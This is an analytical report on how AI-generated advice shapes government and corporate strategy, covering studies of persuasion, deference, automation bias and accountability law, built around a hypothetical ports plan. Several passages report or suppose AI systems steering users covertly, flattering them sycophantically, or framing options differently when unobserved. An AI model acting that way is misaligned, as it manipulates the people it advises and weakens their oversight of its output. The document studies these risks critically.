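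The effect on confidence was largest for the people who had sounded least sure. This is a problem for strategic advice, where doubt is often the most useful thing an adviser can convey. An official who writes "the traffic forecast might support a new terminal" could approve every word of a much firmer version and send it to the minister. However, the writers in the study were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a career official may edit more carefully.

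Readers may respond to the author's identity as well as to the text. *When GenAI writes public foresight reports* (2025) used an online experiment with 307 participants to study how perceived and actual authorship affect people's willingness to read government reports about the future and how convincing they find them. Both kinds of authorship matter for policy, because a disclosure label changes only who readers think wrote a report, while using a model can change its content.

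Drafting with an AI assistant can also change the writer's own opinion. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 participants, which are described in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first experiment, people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools. Some used an assistant that the researchers had programmed to suggest phrases in favor of testing, which the writer could accept by pressing a key. Afterward, their opinions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided.

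About 30% of the people with the assistant never accepted a suggestion, but their opinions were also closer to its position. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect. The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand and covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The opinions of people with the assistant again moved toward its position, while the control group's did not. Most participants considered the assistant balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

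If the same thing happens in ministries, having an official write the plan herself is less protection than it seems. She might start with no view on the large port and finish the draft favoring it. But the experiments measured opinions shortly after a single essay, so they cannot show whether the shift lasts or whether it would occur in someone who has worked on ports for twenty years.

### When warnings fail

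Telling people about the bias did not help in these experiments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote and told others afterward, but neither group's opinions shifted any less. Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but these writers edited the AI text no more often than others.

A warning did have an effect in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT openly tried to change their minds on an economic question, and it was less persuasive when they had been told it was politically biased. The warning linked ChatGPT to their opponents by describing its training data as skewed toward the other political party. It also came before an open argument, which people know how to resist, whereas suggested phrases appear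 while a person is busy writing a sentence.

However, ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus view among economists, so the warning made people less receptive to advice that was probably right. A minister who distrusts everything a model writes would avoid being steered by it, but she would also miss good advice.

Changing people's opinions does not always change their decisions either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI adviser, another person or nobody. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. A ministry has less reason to worry about a persuasive adviser if nobody acts on the persuasion. However, the donors already knew their options, and even people who resist persuasion cannot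 choose an option they have never heard of.

### Accident, vendor or model

A missing scenario looks the same whether the model overlooked it, a vendor had it removed, or the model left it out to pursue an aim of its own. The evidence for these three possibilities differs greatly.

The evidence is strongest for unintended steering. In experiments, models named fewer solutions to poverty or rated an argument by its source without being asked to. Phan and colleagues describe the uneven treatment of political topics as manipulation, but they measured differences between answers, which do not show intent. Most of these studies took place outside government, so they show that the tendency exists but not how many real plans it has changed.

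There is good evidence that deliberate steering by a developer or vendor would work. Williams-Ceci and colleagues only had to program an assistant to take one side. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a similar effect using true statements. In two experiments with 529 people, a model wrote explanations for product recommendations, and each explanation included a verified fact about sustainability. Stating the fact plainly left people's choices at chance. Describing its good consequences, or mentioning that other people choose such products, roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice, which would raise an even split to about two in three. A contractor who wanted the ministry to choose the large port could use the same method without saying anything false.

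There is much less evidence that anyone has done this to a government. The nearest public case is from May 2025, when xAI said that someone had changed its chatbot Grok's instructions without authorization, making it give a particular response on a political topic. People noticed because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. A more careful person would bias only a few valuable decisions, which tests of a model's average bias would probably miss. Customers also usually cannot see the vendor's instructions, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

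The evidence is thinnest for steering by the model itself. *Value Leakage* comes closest, with its finding that models' own preferences can bias their recommendations. This is a reason for concern, but a preference can affect an answer without the model planning to influence the user, much as a person who loves the sea might recommend too many beach holidays. Stronger evidence would be a model that framed options differently when it had reason to believe nobody would check.

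### How this differs from human advice

Human advisers steer decisions in these ways too. Officials leave out options they consider hopeless, and consultants choose measures that make their recommendation look good. The Institute for Government compares checking a model's draft to checking another official's work, since people also make mistakes and reveal biases. That comparison is right for many errors. Few of the studies on AI framing include a human adviser for comparison, so most cannot show that models frame choices worse than people do.

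People usually know something about a human adviser's interests. If an engineering firm that builds large terminals recommends one, the minister will discount the advice. A model, by contrast, has no obvious interests, and Phan and colleagues note that people often see models as neutral. If a model leans toward large ports, the minister can't tell from the model which way to correct.

A human adviser's shortlist also has a history, which the director can trace by asking who drew it up, reading the earlier drafts and finding the colleague who objected when the team dropped an option. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) notes that shoppers can inspect a store's shelves or a website's inventory, whereas a model assembles its set of alternatives as it answers. There may never have been a longer list from which options were removed. If an official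 asks the model what it left out, the answer will be newly generated text, not a record.

Ministries that consult the same model share its biases, and asking a second model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that different models' forecasting errors are highly correlated. If models also tend to omit the same things from scenarios, the second may leave out the same blockage as the first.

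In one respect, a model's framing is easier to challenge than a person's, because rerunning a model takes little effort. The official can remove the minister's name from the prompt, have the model argue for the smaller ports, or ask for five ways the large port could fail, but someone has to think of asking. An official who was working at a port when its main route closed will look for the blockage in the table, while one who learned about ports from a model's summaries may not realize it is missing.

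## How much people defer to AI advice

A model's preferences and framing affect a strategy only if people act on what it writes. Deference means adopting an adviser's recommendation instead of relying on one's own judgment. Researchers have measured it in managers, police officers, pension savers and students, mostly with tasks that take minutes and are far simpler than writing a ports plan.

### Measuring deference

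In a typical experiment, people answer a question, see some advice and answer again. Their weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that they move:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the ports official first estimates that a new terminal would attract 100 extra ships a year, a model's estimate is 160, and she settles on 130. Her weight on advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the model, 1 that she adopted its estimate, and a negative weight that she moved away from it.

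How far an official should move toward a model's estimate depends on how accurate each of them is. If neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight on the model's estimate is a²/(a² + b²), where a is the typical size of the official's error and b that of the model's. If they are equally accurate, she should move halfway. If the model's typical error is half of hers, the best weight is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and an official who moves only halfway defers too little. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically make this mistake with human advisers, moving toward the advice but staying too close to their own first answer.

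The formula needs a first answer, so it can't measure deference when the official asks the model before forming a view, even though she may be deferring completely. A weight of 1 also doesn't show why she accepted the advice. She may have checked the model's figures against the port studies or been in a hurry.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. People may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a minister overlooks a blocked shipping route that the model left out of its scenarios. They may also act on wrong advice, such as an inflated traffic forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of both errors from aviation and monitoring tasks with older automated systems. It also describes evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias appears to vary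 with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion and can be just as harmful. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

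*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in experiments that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy.

### Managers and city forecasts

The experiment with participants most like real strategists is *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Some then consulted ChatGPT, and others discussed the question with peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

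The researchers suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends and lacked the caution that emotions give people, and that managers trusted it because it seemed authoritative. Discussion among peers also has social dynamics that a chatbot cannot reproduce. The Aristotle trial likewise found that AI could raise managers' confidence without improving the average plan.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change experienced managers' minds for the worse. It is much weaker evidence that managers should generally prefer their peers' advice to a model's, because everyone forecast the same company's share price, and a single rise or fall could largely determine which group forecast better.

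*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a task closer to government, the City Manager Game. In it, 69 people acted as city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant program. They played as part of a university course assignment, so they were not a sample of real managers. After making each initial forecast, they saw a number labeled as advice from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had chosen all the numbers beforehand.

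The average weight on advice, meaning the share of the distance players moved from their first forecast toward the advice, was 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. When the researchers fitted a single weight to all the rounds with each adviser, they got 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. The second method gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the player's first forecast, so people probably moved a larger share of the distance in those rounds. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether people preferred AI or human advice.

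When players saw advice from both AI systems, the fitted weights were 0.37 on the city's AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast. The weight on their own forecast was also 0.35 when they saw only the city's AI. If an official who asks a second model behaves like these players, about two thirds of her answer will come from AI systems that could share the same error, though she may feel that she has balanced her sources.

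Players differed widely in how often they saw the personal AI's advice. In ten rounds, they had to type a code within a time limit to see it. Twenty of the 69 players never saw it, and three saw it every time. Players got the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code. Many of those who tried the longer code ran out of time, and the codes always came in the same order, so the drop can't be attributed only to people wanting the advice less.

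Human advisers may change their advice if they expect people to consult AI. Suppose an official thinks the right traffic forecast is 100 and expects the minister's chatbot to say 140. If the minister will average the two forecasts, the official can get her to 100 by saying 60, but if she doesn't consult the chatbot, she is left with a forecast of 60. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that an adviser who wants a particular outcome should skew their advice further to offset the chatbot's the more likely the other person is to consult it.

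When the researchers tried this kind of exaggeration in the game, the average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if exaggeration did reduce error, a minister whose officials used it could no longer take their figures at face value.

### Public servants who follow selectively

Public servants do not always follow AI advice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, presented 124 Dutch police officers with three imaginary crimes. Officers chose between two places to help close off the area, with advice from a mock AI system that predicted escape routes. They trusted and followed the advice when it matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation to the advice did not make them trust it more.

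Records of real decisions show a similar pattern. *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether the government should intervene in a family. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low risk scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm overemphasized the family's past or lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

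The caseworkers' decisions had real consequences for families, so their behavior is stronger evidence about government than that of students playing a game. But they were deciding individual cases rather than strategy, and their tool gave only a numerical risk score, whereas a language model can write several pages supporting its recommendation and answer an official's objections.

An officer who accepts only advice that confirms his view will avoid some of the system's errors, but the system cannot correct his own. If a ports official already favors the large port and a sycophantic model also recommends it, she may treat the recommendation as independent support.

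Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, members of the public switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 18% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 8% for cadets.

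The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained as when told that it was still being tested. This information made almost no difference to the public. Taking an adviser's testing into account is sensible, and military training may encourage it. But the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI could also explain part of the difference.

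The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that the researchers counted every AI recommendation in the easier rounds, even when it matched the participant's first answer. Participants who already agreed with correct advice had no reason to switch, so keeping their answer was not a rejection of the advice.

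The police officers, caseworkers and cadets could all compare the advice with their own view, but an official who starts a ports plan by asking a chatbot has none yet. The chatbot's advice may also affect how she responds to human experts later. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital were given access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot often warned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such warnings. Patients with access followed their doctors' advice less and were less satisfied.

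A minister who asks a chatbot about ports before meeting her officials could similarly become less willing to accept their advice. That might be useful if the officials are wrong. A study that measured only how far she moved toward the chatbot's answer would miss her officials' loss of influence.

### Pension choices and written plans

Choi and colleagues studied a choice that, like most strategies, has no single correct answer. In spring 2024, they asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide an imaginary pension among eleven investment products, with a possible bonus based on how their choices performed. All the participants had workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk. The researchers then showed each participant one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and let them revise their portfolio. One recommendation was risky and concentrated in a few products, and the other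 was safer and more spread out.

The researchers scored each portfolio on a scale where 0 was the safer recommendation and 1 was the riskier one. The two groups' average scores would have been about the same if everyone had ignored the advice, and one unit apart if everyone had adopted it. They were about 0.37 apart, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations passed through to people's choices.

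About 81% of participants revised their portfolio. Of those, 95% moved toward the recommendation they saw, closing about half the gap on average. A short explanation of the advice made no clear difference. People who wrongly believed their own portfolio was better than the recommended one revised as much as others, but less of their revision was toward the AI's advice.

If this result carried over to a ministry, it would limit but not remove the influence of a model's default preferences. Suppose one model recommends spending 80% of a ports budget on the large port and another recommends 40%. With a pass-through of 37%, two otherwise similar ministries using different models would end up about 15 percentage points apart (0.37 × 40). In the pension experiment, the advice changed how much risk people took but did not clearly improve their expected return for that risk.

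The pension savers had to choose a portfolio before they saw any advice, which may have limited their deference. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) examined written plans, which are closer to what a ministry produces. When participants asked for AI advice, 53% of the plans they submitted were more than 80% similar to it on a standard measure of text similarity, compared with 5% when they declined the advice.

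Some of this gap may be due to selection, since people without a good plan of their own had more reason to ask. People who were less confident in their own planning, or more confident in the AI's, also stayed closer to its text. An official new to ports would probably rely on the model most, but she would also be the least able to find its mistakes.

### Following wrong answers

To measure how often people accept AI errors, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

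The three experiments had 1,372 participants in total. In the first, some people worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time.

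People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Getting more wrong answers did not clearly reduce their confidence.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. The experiment is better evidence that people adopt the answers than that they stop reasoning, because it recorded what they answered, and someone could follow a wrong answer after trying and failing to check it. The result may be the same for a ministry, but officials who don't check need a reason to, whereas those who check and fail need to know more about ports.

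People who trusted AI more used the chatbot more and followed its wrong answers more often. People with higher scores on a short reasoning test resisted wrong answers better in the first experiment, but the scores did not predict who followed the chatbot in the second. People who enjoy thinking hard used the chatbot less in the first experiment, but once they had consulted it, they were not clearly less likely to follow it.

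The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. The time limit made them less accurate, but there was no clear evidence that it made them worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Correct AI answers could make up for the lack of time, so a minister with a deadline has good reason to consult a model but less time to check its answers.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without rewards or feedback rejected 20%. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious of it.

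They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment cannot show how much the rewards and the feedback each contributed, because the same people received both. A ministry can reward careful checking, but it can't tell an official within seconds whether she was right to recommend the large port.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Deferring to an adviser that is sometimes wrong can make people more accurate. In the first experiment, people answered 45.8% of the questions correctly without AI. With access to the chatbot, they answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The last two figures include questions on which people did not consult the chatbot.

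If the AI is right with probability p, average accuracy with access is 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p). This equals 45.8 when p is about 36%. Using the rounded figures of a 25-point gain from correct AI and a 15-point loss from wrong AI, the threshold is 15/(25 + 15) = 37.5%. Above that level, access helps on average with questions like these, even though people follow most of the wrong answers. The same calculation for the third experiment gives different thresholds:

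| | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Motivated people were better at rejecting the AI's errors, but the AI had to be more accurate before it helped them. They did much better than less motivated people when working without it, so they had less to gain from its advice and more to lose. A ministry with excellent ports experts should therefore require a more accurate model than a ministry with no experts. Neither ministry should use these percentages as a standard, because real questions differ from puzzles and real models do not make mistakes at random.

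People can also defer too little. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved as they did in the first experiment, they would have answered about 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% if they had copied all its answers. In practice, they might have learned to consult a better chatbot more often.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful. If an error caused by the AI does three times as much harm as a correct answer gained from it does good, the threshold in the first experiment rises from 36% to about 63%. For a breakwater that the ministry cannot undo, the ratio of harm to good could be much higher.

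The harm from deference therefore comes from errors that nobody notices. If the official accepts a wrong traffic forecast but a colleague catches it before the minister commits the money, the team loses an afternoon. Otherwise, the country may build a terminal it does not need.

### When AI advice has less effect than expected

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether a sycophantic adviser makes people more extreme by telling them that they are right. The study had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decisions, including investment choices, forecasts and support for public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI chatbot, and others decided without one.

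The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that it would move those choices further apart, but only one of the 30 tasks showed a significant effect in that direction.

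The chatbot's information probably influenced people more than its flattery did. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were more accurate. A more sycophantic version brought people's choices together less, but still did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot did. This is good evidence against the idea that today's AI advice usually just confirms what people already want to do.

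People who disagree can end up making similar choices because both sides move toward the same model's advice, so this convergence is not evidence that they ignore AI. It might help ministers agree when a cabinet is split over a ports plan. But if ten port authorities consult one model, their strategies could become more alike and their mistakes more likely to coincide.

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people trusted the AI adviser more than the human one but donated about the same amount. This seems to show that people can think well of an AI adviser without acting on its advice. Out of a possible £97 lottery prize, participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no adviser. These differences were not statistically significant.

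One possible explanation is that the AI adapted its advice to the people it was advising. It affirmed the user's intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

Similar donations therefore do not show that people resisted the AI. If a model recommends something close to what a person already wants, she can follow it fully and hardly change her decision. A stronger recommendation, such as giving away the whole prize, would better test how much she defers. Tests in ministries have the same problem. An official who rarely changes her mind after using a model may be thinking independently, or the model's advice may match what she already thought.

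### What happens over months

The results of these experiments differ partly because they measure different things. Some measure how far people move toward a suggested number, and others measure whether people accept errors or how far apart people with opposing views are. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) concludes that earlier research does not justify a general claim that executives either always defer to AI or reject it. The newer evidence fits that conclusion. Public servants with firm views often ignored advice they disliked, while people who asked a chatbot for a puzzle answer or a plan usually stayed close to its response.

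Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions, but a ministry may use the same model for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An official who has read a dozen good drafts from a model has less reason to read the next one closely.

Deferring more to AI advice does not necessarily make the results worse. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 20 of every 100 drafts, and a careful ministry official catches 12 of them, so eight get through. A better model makes serious errors in only five, but the official has stopped checking, so all five get through. The ministry now has fewer errors, but nobody there knows about them. If the model later gets worse, or is used in a situation it handles badly, the ministry may not notice.

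We found no study that follows real strategists or ministers over months and measures how far they defer to AI, and this is the main gap in the evidence. The study of a year of meetings at Giesswein comes closest in length and subject, but the researchers took part in the meetings, operated ChatGPT themselves, and did not record each executive's view before and after ChatGPT's advice. The child welfare transcripts record real decisions, but these were about individual families rather than strategy.

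A useful study would have officials write down their preferred option before consulting a model, then compare it with the model's advice and their final recommendation. Repeating this for a year would show whether officials shift further toward the model's advice over time. The study would also need independent experts to check the advice for errors. Otherwise, researchers couldn't distinguish officials who had learned to trust a good model from those who had stopped checking a bad one.

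## Who answers for a strategy that AI helped to form

An official who adopts a model's recommendation without checking it may have no reasons of her own to give if the plan goes wrong. This can create an accountability gap, in which a decision does harm and nobody can properly explain or answer for it.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability for a strategy therefore requires an identifiable person who made the decision, can give the real reasons for it, can be questioned about it, and faces consequences if they decided badly. A ministry can meet only some of these requirements.

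### The ports plan from analyst to minister

Suppose an analyst at a transport ministry asks a model for ways to relieve congestion at a large port. The model lists eight, and she passes them on. Her director cuts the list to three, and the minister chooses to expand the port. None of the eight options was a rail link to an inland depot, which might have cleared containers faster without a new terminal. Two years later, with the terminal half built and over budget, a parliamentary committee asks why the ministry never considered rail.

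The committee knows who decided to expand the port, because the minister signed the plan. But nobody decided against the rail link. The analyst did not reject it, the director never saw it, and the minister chose among options that did not include it.

The minister can sincerely explain why the large port beat the other options on cost and jobs, but when the committee asks about rail, she can say only that it was not on the list. The director refers the committee to the analyst, who says that she asked a model. If the analyst did not save the conversation, she can only ask the model again, and the new answer may well include a rail link.

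The ministry could also give reasons that are not the real ones. If the analyst asks the model why rail was unsuitable, the model will probably write a fluent case about steep gradients and high costs. That case may be sound and help the committee judge the plan, but it would mislead them about how the ministry made the plan, since nobody had thought about gradients at the time.

Questioning is most useful before the decision. The Institute for Government notes that senior officials and ministers typically ask policy makers how they reached a conclusion, to check its quality and bring out the trade-offs. This works less well if an analyst left the thinking to an AI system, because she can answer questions about the text of her memo but not about why it leaves something out.

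The hardest part of accountability to arrange is consequences for mistakes. Voters can punish the minister if she is still in office. It is harder to justify penalizing the analyst, who followed the ministry's rules, or the contractor, whose software worked as described. The ministry can stop using the model, but that does not penalize anyone who made a mistake.

Before ministries used AI, a person had usually dropped the missing option, and the committee could call that person as a witness.

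### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the results. He called this "the problem of many hands". He proposed judging each person by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, rather than simply blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group.

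Using an AI model increases the number of people who can influence a strategy. For example, the people who rated the model's answers during training and the contractor who wrote its system prompt may all have influenced a shortlist of ports, though most of them have never heard of the ports on it.

Involving many people can also weaken checking. Suppose the analyst, the director and the minister's adviser would each have an independent 50% chance of noticing the missing rail link if they checked carefully. All three would then miss it one time in eight (0.5³). If each instead assumes that the others have checked, and their individual chances fall to 10%, all three would miss it 73% of the time (0.9³).

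Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people normally hold a machine's operator responsible because the operator can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its operator nor its manufacturer could predict. Matthias concluded that blaming either would then be unjust, so society must stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

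One reply is that the person who chose to rely on the machine stays responsible. Johannes Himmelreich defends a version of this in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He disputes the assumption that military commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The disagreement is largely about how much a person has to foresee to be responsible. Someone who drives with untested brakes is responsible for the crash even if they could not have known where the brakes would fail. Similarly, a minister might be responsible for relying on an unchecked model even if they could not have predicted its mistake.

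Matthias's argument applies best to a system that acts by itself, such as one that moves maintenance money between ports without approval. It applies much less to advice. The minister could question the recommendation and reject it, so she is responsible for choosing the large port. Thompson's problem fits the ports plan better, because the difficulty is working out who contributed what.

The missing rail link is a harder case because the minister did not know it had been left out. But she and her director could have known that models leave out options, and could have asked a ports engineer for a second list. They are therefore responsible for a careless process, though not for rejecting rail.

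This reply is weaker when the person who signs did not choose to rely on AI. Scottish Government officials, responding to an information request, described the government's own use of generative AI as generally "an operational matter" (*Use of large language models and ChatGPT in the public sector*, 2026). They held no records of ministers advising public bodies on the subject. A minister in such a government could sign a plan without having decided that her staff should use a model to write it.

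If a department expects an analyst to use an AI assistant and gives her an hour to review fifty pages, it would be unfair to blame her for everything she misses. Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 article, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Making someone responsible for an AI system's output is fair only if they have the time, knowledge and authority to reject it.

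### Directors' duties

Section 173 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires a company director to "exercise independent judgment". The government's explanatory notes to the Act add that directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others, by delegation or otherwise, unless the company's constitution authorizes it. Directors can still take advice, and according to the law firm RPC's *Oscars 2026*, they may rely on it if they use their own judgment in deciding whether to follow it.

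A British board can therefore ask a model which market to enter, but would probably breach this duty by adopting the answer without considering it. The standard articles for British private companies let directors delegate their powers to a "person or committee", and a model is neither. A company could write different articles, but directors would still have to show that they had used reasonable care.

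Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, their directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees or board committees. They can also rely on "any other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care, for matters they reasonably believe to be within that person's expertise.

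AI output does not clearly qualify as advice that directors can rely on. The legal services firm OGC argues in a Mondaq article that an AI system is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgment or take legal responsibility. On this view, directors can rely on the people who use and validate the AI, but not on its output alone.

Directors guard against faulty tools by making sure the tools are good enough, and against mistaken experts by questioning them. In *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, Langenbucher (2024) argues that neither method works well on an AI system whose workings the directors do not understand, because they cannot tell which variables drove its forecast and because an exchange with a language model only resembles a conversation with an expert.

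The statute's wording does not cover a model, even if a director correctly objects that human experts cannot always explain their judgments either.

German courts require directors who take expert advice to do more than rely on it in good faith. Directors must also check whether the advice is plausible in light of their own knowledge and experience. Langenbucher describes a case in which an executive board followed a lawyer's strategy for raising capital. The lawyer sat on the company's supervisory board, and courts later declared the strategy illegal. The court rejected the executives' defense that they had relied on him in good faith.

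Directors could apply the same plausibility check to a model's advice. It would catch some absurd recommendations, but directors might also reject correct advice that surprised them and accept wrong advice that matched their views, as the Dutch police officers tended to do.

In Delaware, the directors' protection may depend on how the advice reaches them. The statute's test of expertise applies to outsiders but not to officers and employees. If a port company's finance chief includes a model's traffic forecast in her report, the board can say it relied on an officer, but it can't say that if the directors get the same forecast directly from the model.

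A court might disregard this difference. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a site on corporate law, warns that formal reliance may offer little protection to a board that delegates oversight entirely to an AI system and never reconsiders whether this is reasonable. The finance chief's name on the forecast should give the board little protection if everyone knew that she had not checked it. These are legal commentators' readings of the statute, not court rulings.

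Directors who lose this protection are not automatically liable. Delaware courts presume that directors acted with care and typically require gross negligence to find otherwise. Delaware law also lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for many careless decisions made in good faith. A board that discussed a model's bad advice and then followed it would probably face angry shareholders, but its directors might never have to pay anything.

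Delaware's code requires every director to be a natural person, so a company there could consult an AI system at every meeting but could not make it a director.

### Ministers' duties

In parliamentary systems such as Britain's, ministers answer to parliament for their departments' policies and decisions, including work by officials they have never met. This convention also covers AI-assisted work, because it never required the minister to have done the work herself. It gives parliament someone to question, but it cannot ensure that she knows why an AI-assisted shortlist left out an option such as rail. The consequences for ministers are also mostly political, so a minister with a loyal majority may face none.

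In May 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the British Cabinet Office had used AI to help draft legislation and policy. Nick Thomas-Symonds, a minister there, replied in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that legislative drafters most often used AI to check and critique drafts. He said that producing the draft "remains the responsibility of a lead human drafter".

For policy, he mentioned only general guidance and training for civil servants. The answer identifies who is responsible for the text of a law, but nobody similarly responsible for policy advice. A lead drafter could make sure that a ports bill accurately carries out the minister's decision without knowing how the ministry chose the port.

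English law does not generally require public bodies to give reasons, but courts require them in some situations and particular statutes require them in others. Under the Planning Act 2008, for example, a national policy statement, such as the one for ports, must give reasons for its policy. A court can examine whether the published reasons are adequate, but it would have more difficulty finding out whether the minister held them when she decided or an AI model generated them later.

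European environmental law comes closer to addressing the problem of the missing option. A 2001 directive requires public authorities to assess reasonable alternatives to certain plans, including many transport plans, and to outline why they selected the alternatives they examined. A ministry subject to this law could not easily defend its shortlist by saying that a model had produced it. But someone would have to notice that rail was missing and challenge the plan in time.

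The public also needs records. American federal agencies must by law make and preserve records that adequately document their policies and decisions. Britain has laws on preserving and archiving public records, but no general statutory duty to create them. Its freedom-of-information law covers only information an authority holds, so if the analyst never saved her conversation with the model, there may be nothing to request.

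A prompt may stay secret even if it is saved, because British authorities can withhold information about the formulation of government policy when the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure. The government has refused broad requests for prompts. Its defense ministry does not centrally track AI use in policy documents.

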